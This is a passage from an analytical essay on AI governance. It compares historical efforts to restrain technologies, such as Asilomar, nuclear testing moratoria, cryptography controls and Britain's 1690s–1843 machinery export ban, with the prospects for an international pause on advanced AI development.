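Government backing worked best where scientists had already agreed on what to restrict. The NIH made rules based on the Asilomar agreement a condition of its grants, which extended them to people who had not attended. When the US government replaced the flu researchers' voluntary pause with its own, restraint no longer depended on researchers volunteering, but officials eventually stopped much more than the experiments that had caused alarm. The NSA tried to control cryptography without persuading researchers that their work was dangerous, and it failed.

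With nuclear weapons, the government took over the work and then raced to build them. The events of 1939 to 1942 suggest that war and rivalry caused both the takeover and the race, rather than that the takeover ended restraint by giving the decision to officials responsible for defence. Szilard wanted both secrecy and faster research because he feared a German bomb, and the same fear later brought in government money. The army's takeover did not end a halt in research, because physicists had not halted it.

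Later events show that governments that own a dangerous technology can either hold back or race. In 1958 governments owned every nuclear weapon, and three of them stopped testing for almost three years. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union expanded its own programme, which was also state-run. Rivalry does not decide the outcome alone either, since the test moratorium began during the Cold War.

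Government ownership could still have made the nuclear race worse, because it gave weapons projects access to public money and kept the arguments against them secret. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, argue that secrecy can severely damage both an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. A fair test of ownership's effect would need a government that took over a dangerous technology when it had no serious rival, and none of the eight cases provides one. Private companies started the AI race without a government takeover, so a race can begin without one, but a takeover might still make this race faster.

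### Where AI fits

The leading American AI companies are about as few as the countries that could test a nuclear weapon in 1960. Their heads know one another and have already signed an accord with the president. They could agree on a pause, but they cannot commit Chinese developers or the American or Chinese government to it. People outside these companies can also download open-weight models and build on them, so a much larger group could eventually break the pause.

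Chips resemble enriched uranium in that few factories can make them. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, reports two limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen weights can be copied as many times as the thief likes.

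Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to train AI, which weakens any limit on chips. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that the human brain runs on little energy and learns from little data, so physics does not rule out much larger reductions. Nuclear bomb-makers have had no comparable reduction in the material they need, and still require kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium.

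Profits are probably the largest difference between AI and the biological cases. In the Verfassungsblog essay on abandoned technologies, Maas lists features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own, including a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Mirror bacteria have the first of these, but AI companies can sell each model while they build the next, and they compete with one another. Of these features, AI comes closest to having public aversion, since most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence to wait.

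Secretly racing during a pause may bring a smaller reward than it first appears to. In Gan's model, a country that is behind learns partly from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead suggests. Governments may still find the reward worth a great deal of effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars on defeating inspections. The biologists of 1974 got some assurance from reading one another's papers, but that would be useless against such a rival.

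There is also no agreed test of when AI is safe enough to continue. The NIH could ask whether more than one weakened bacterium in 100 million survived, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a very capable AI will behave as people intend. Finke calls judging when AI risk has fallen far enough an open problem, and thinks any solution involves a trade-off, since conditions that capture the real danger tend to be hard to check. Companies with money at stake will also work hard to satisfy whatever condition governments choose, whether or not this makes AI safer. Finke suggests a fixed pause during which a new organisation would work out the conditions, a more formal version of the meeting that the biologists arranged in 1974.

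Even restraint that matched the best past examples might not be enough for advanced AI. Korzekwa points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a rule that stopped nine out of ten dangerous projects would still fail.

### What scholars make of the comparisons

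Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ. It can provide concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed plans, and it can make radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying the Baruch Plan, but it doesn't help much with estimating whether an AI agreement would succeed, because the differences matter a great deal to that estimate.

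Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, agreement may have to wait until the United States and China both feel vulnerable. By then, somebody may already have trained a dangerous model.

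Vermeer compares four technologies instead of one.

| | Serious security or safety risk | Military and civilian uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that nuclear agreements are a useful guide for AI if dangerous systems remain expensive and need equipment that inspectors can monitor, but that the failed controls on encryption are a warning if those systems become cheap. This is sensible, but one entry in the table is doubtful. Vermeer treats genetic engineering as having no military use because the comparison describes policy at the time of Asilomar. Yet scientists there had already warned about weapons, and the Soviet programme later used the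 technique. If that entry were "yes", genetic engineering would differ from nuclear technology in the table only in being easier to enter.

Other scholars draw much firmer conclusions. Dasdan compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable for cooperation on most of them. Dasdan also uses an index to rank AI breakthroughs as a harder problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The index is, by Dasdan's own description, heuristic, and its scores are one author's judgements, so the ranking adds little evidence beyond the reasons behind it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is more optimistic, and argues that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology constrained bad actors and gave lasting advantages to countries that obeyed them. The safety record of recombinant DNA research supports part of this claim, but the rest is contradicted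 by the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the treaty banning it.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Some economists doubt that any government can hold back a technology with very large economic gains. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the evidence is sparse, because few inventions could have raised output tenfold. Their closest comparison is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which Britain tried to keep to itself.

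Parliament began banning exports of certain machines in the 1690s, and later laws also tried to keep skilled workers from emigrating. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), a history based on government records, finds that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and ended the remaining controls on machinery in 1843.

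William Gladstone, who introduced the 1843 bill, explained why the ban had failed in a parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard. Customs officers did not examine every outgoing parcel, and smugglers sent machines abroad in pieces. When officers seized some of the parts, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owners could buy them back cheaply and export them. The ban covered old machines but missed valuable new ones. Meanwhile, Belgium had developed its own machine industry, with exports averaging £146,000 a year.

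The speech also gives evidence that the ban had once worked. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggling had paid 50 percent more for machinery than British ones, and that the difference fell to 20 or 30 percent after Belgian workshops opened. Since he wanted to repeal the ban, he had little reason to exaggerate its effect. By 1843 the ban protected little. He estimated that repeal would save foreign manufacturers 5 to 10 percent on machines, and opponents of repeal put machinery at no more than 5 percent of the value of the goods, so foreign goods would become at most half a percent cheaper.

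Britain used the machines at home and tried to deny them to everyone else. Foreign manufacturers who saw no danger in them had good reason to buy from smugglers. The export ban is a closer precedent for American export controls on AI chips than for a pause agreed between rivals.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue more broadly that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) They think countries could restrict nuclear power because they had other fuels, and that human cloning has stayed unused because any advantage would take decades to arrive. The three have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Two of them also wrote the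 2023 paper, so the two works are not independent support for the argument.

Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for this claim. They offer an enormous military advantage, yet most countries able to build them have not, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Many of the countries that never built them could rely on an ally's weapons. That makes them weaker counterexamples, but it also suggests that countries will forgo a powerful technology if somebody else provides enough of what they wanted from it. *Technocalvinism*, by Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago, rejects the determinism altogether and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

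Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold AI back for several decades, which is much longer than most proposed pauses. Their argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a moratorium.

They also expect a long restriction to need more and more surveillance as training gets cheaper. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, replies that governments have restricted other technologies without building a global police state. That is reassuring about the first years of a pause, when a forbidden training run would still need thousands of chips, but less so about later years, because few of those technologies became so much easier to make in secret while they were restricted.
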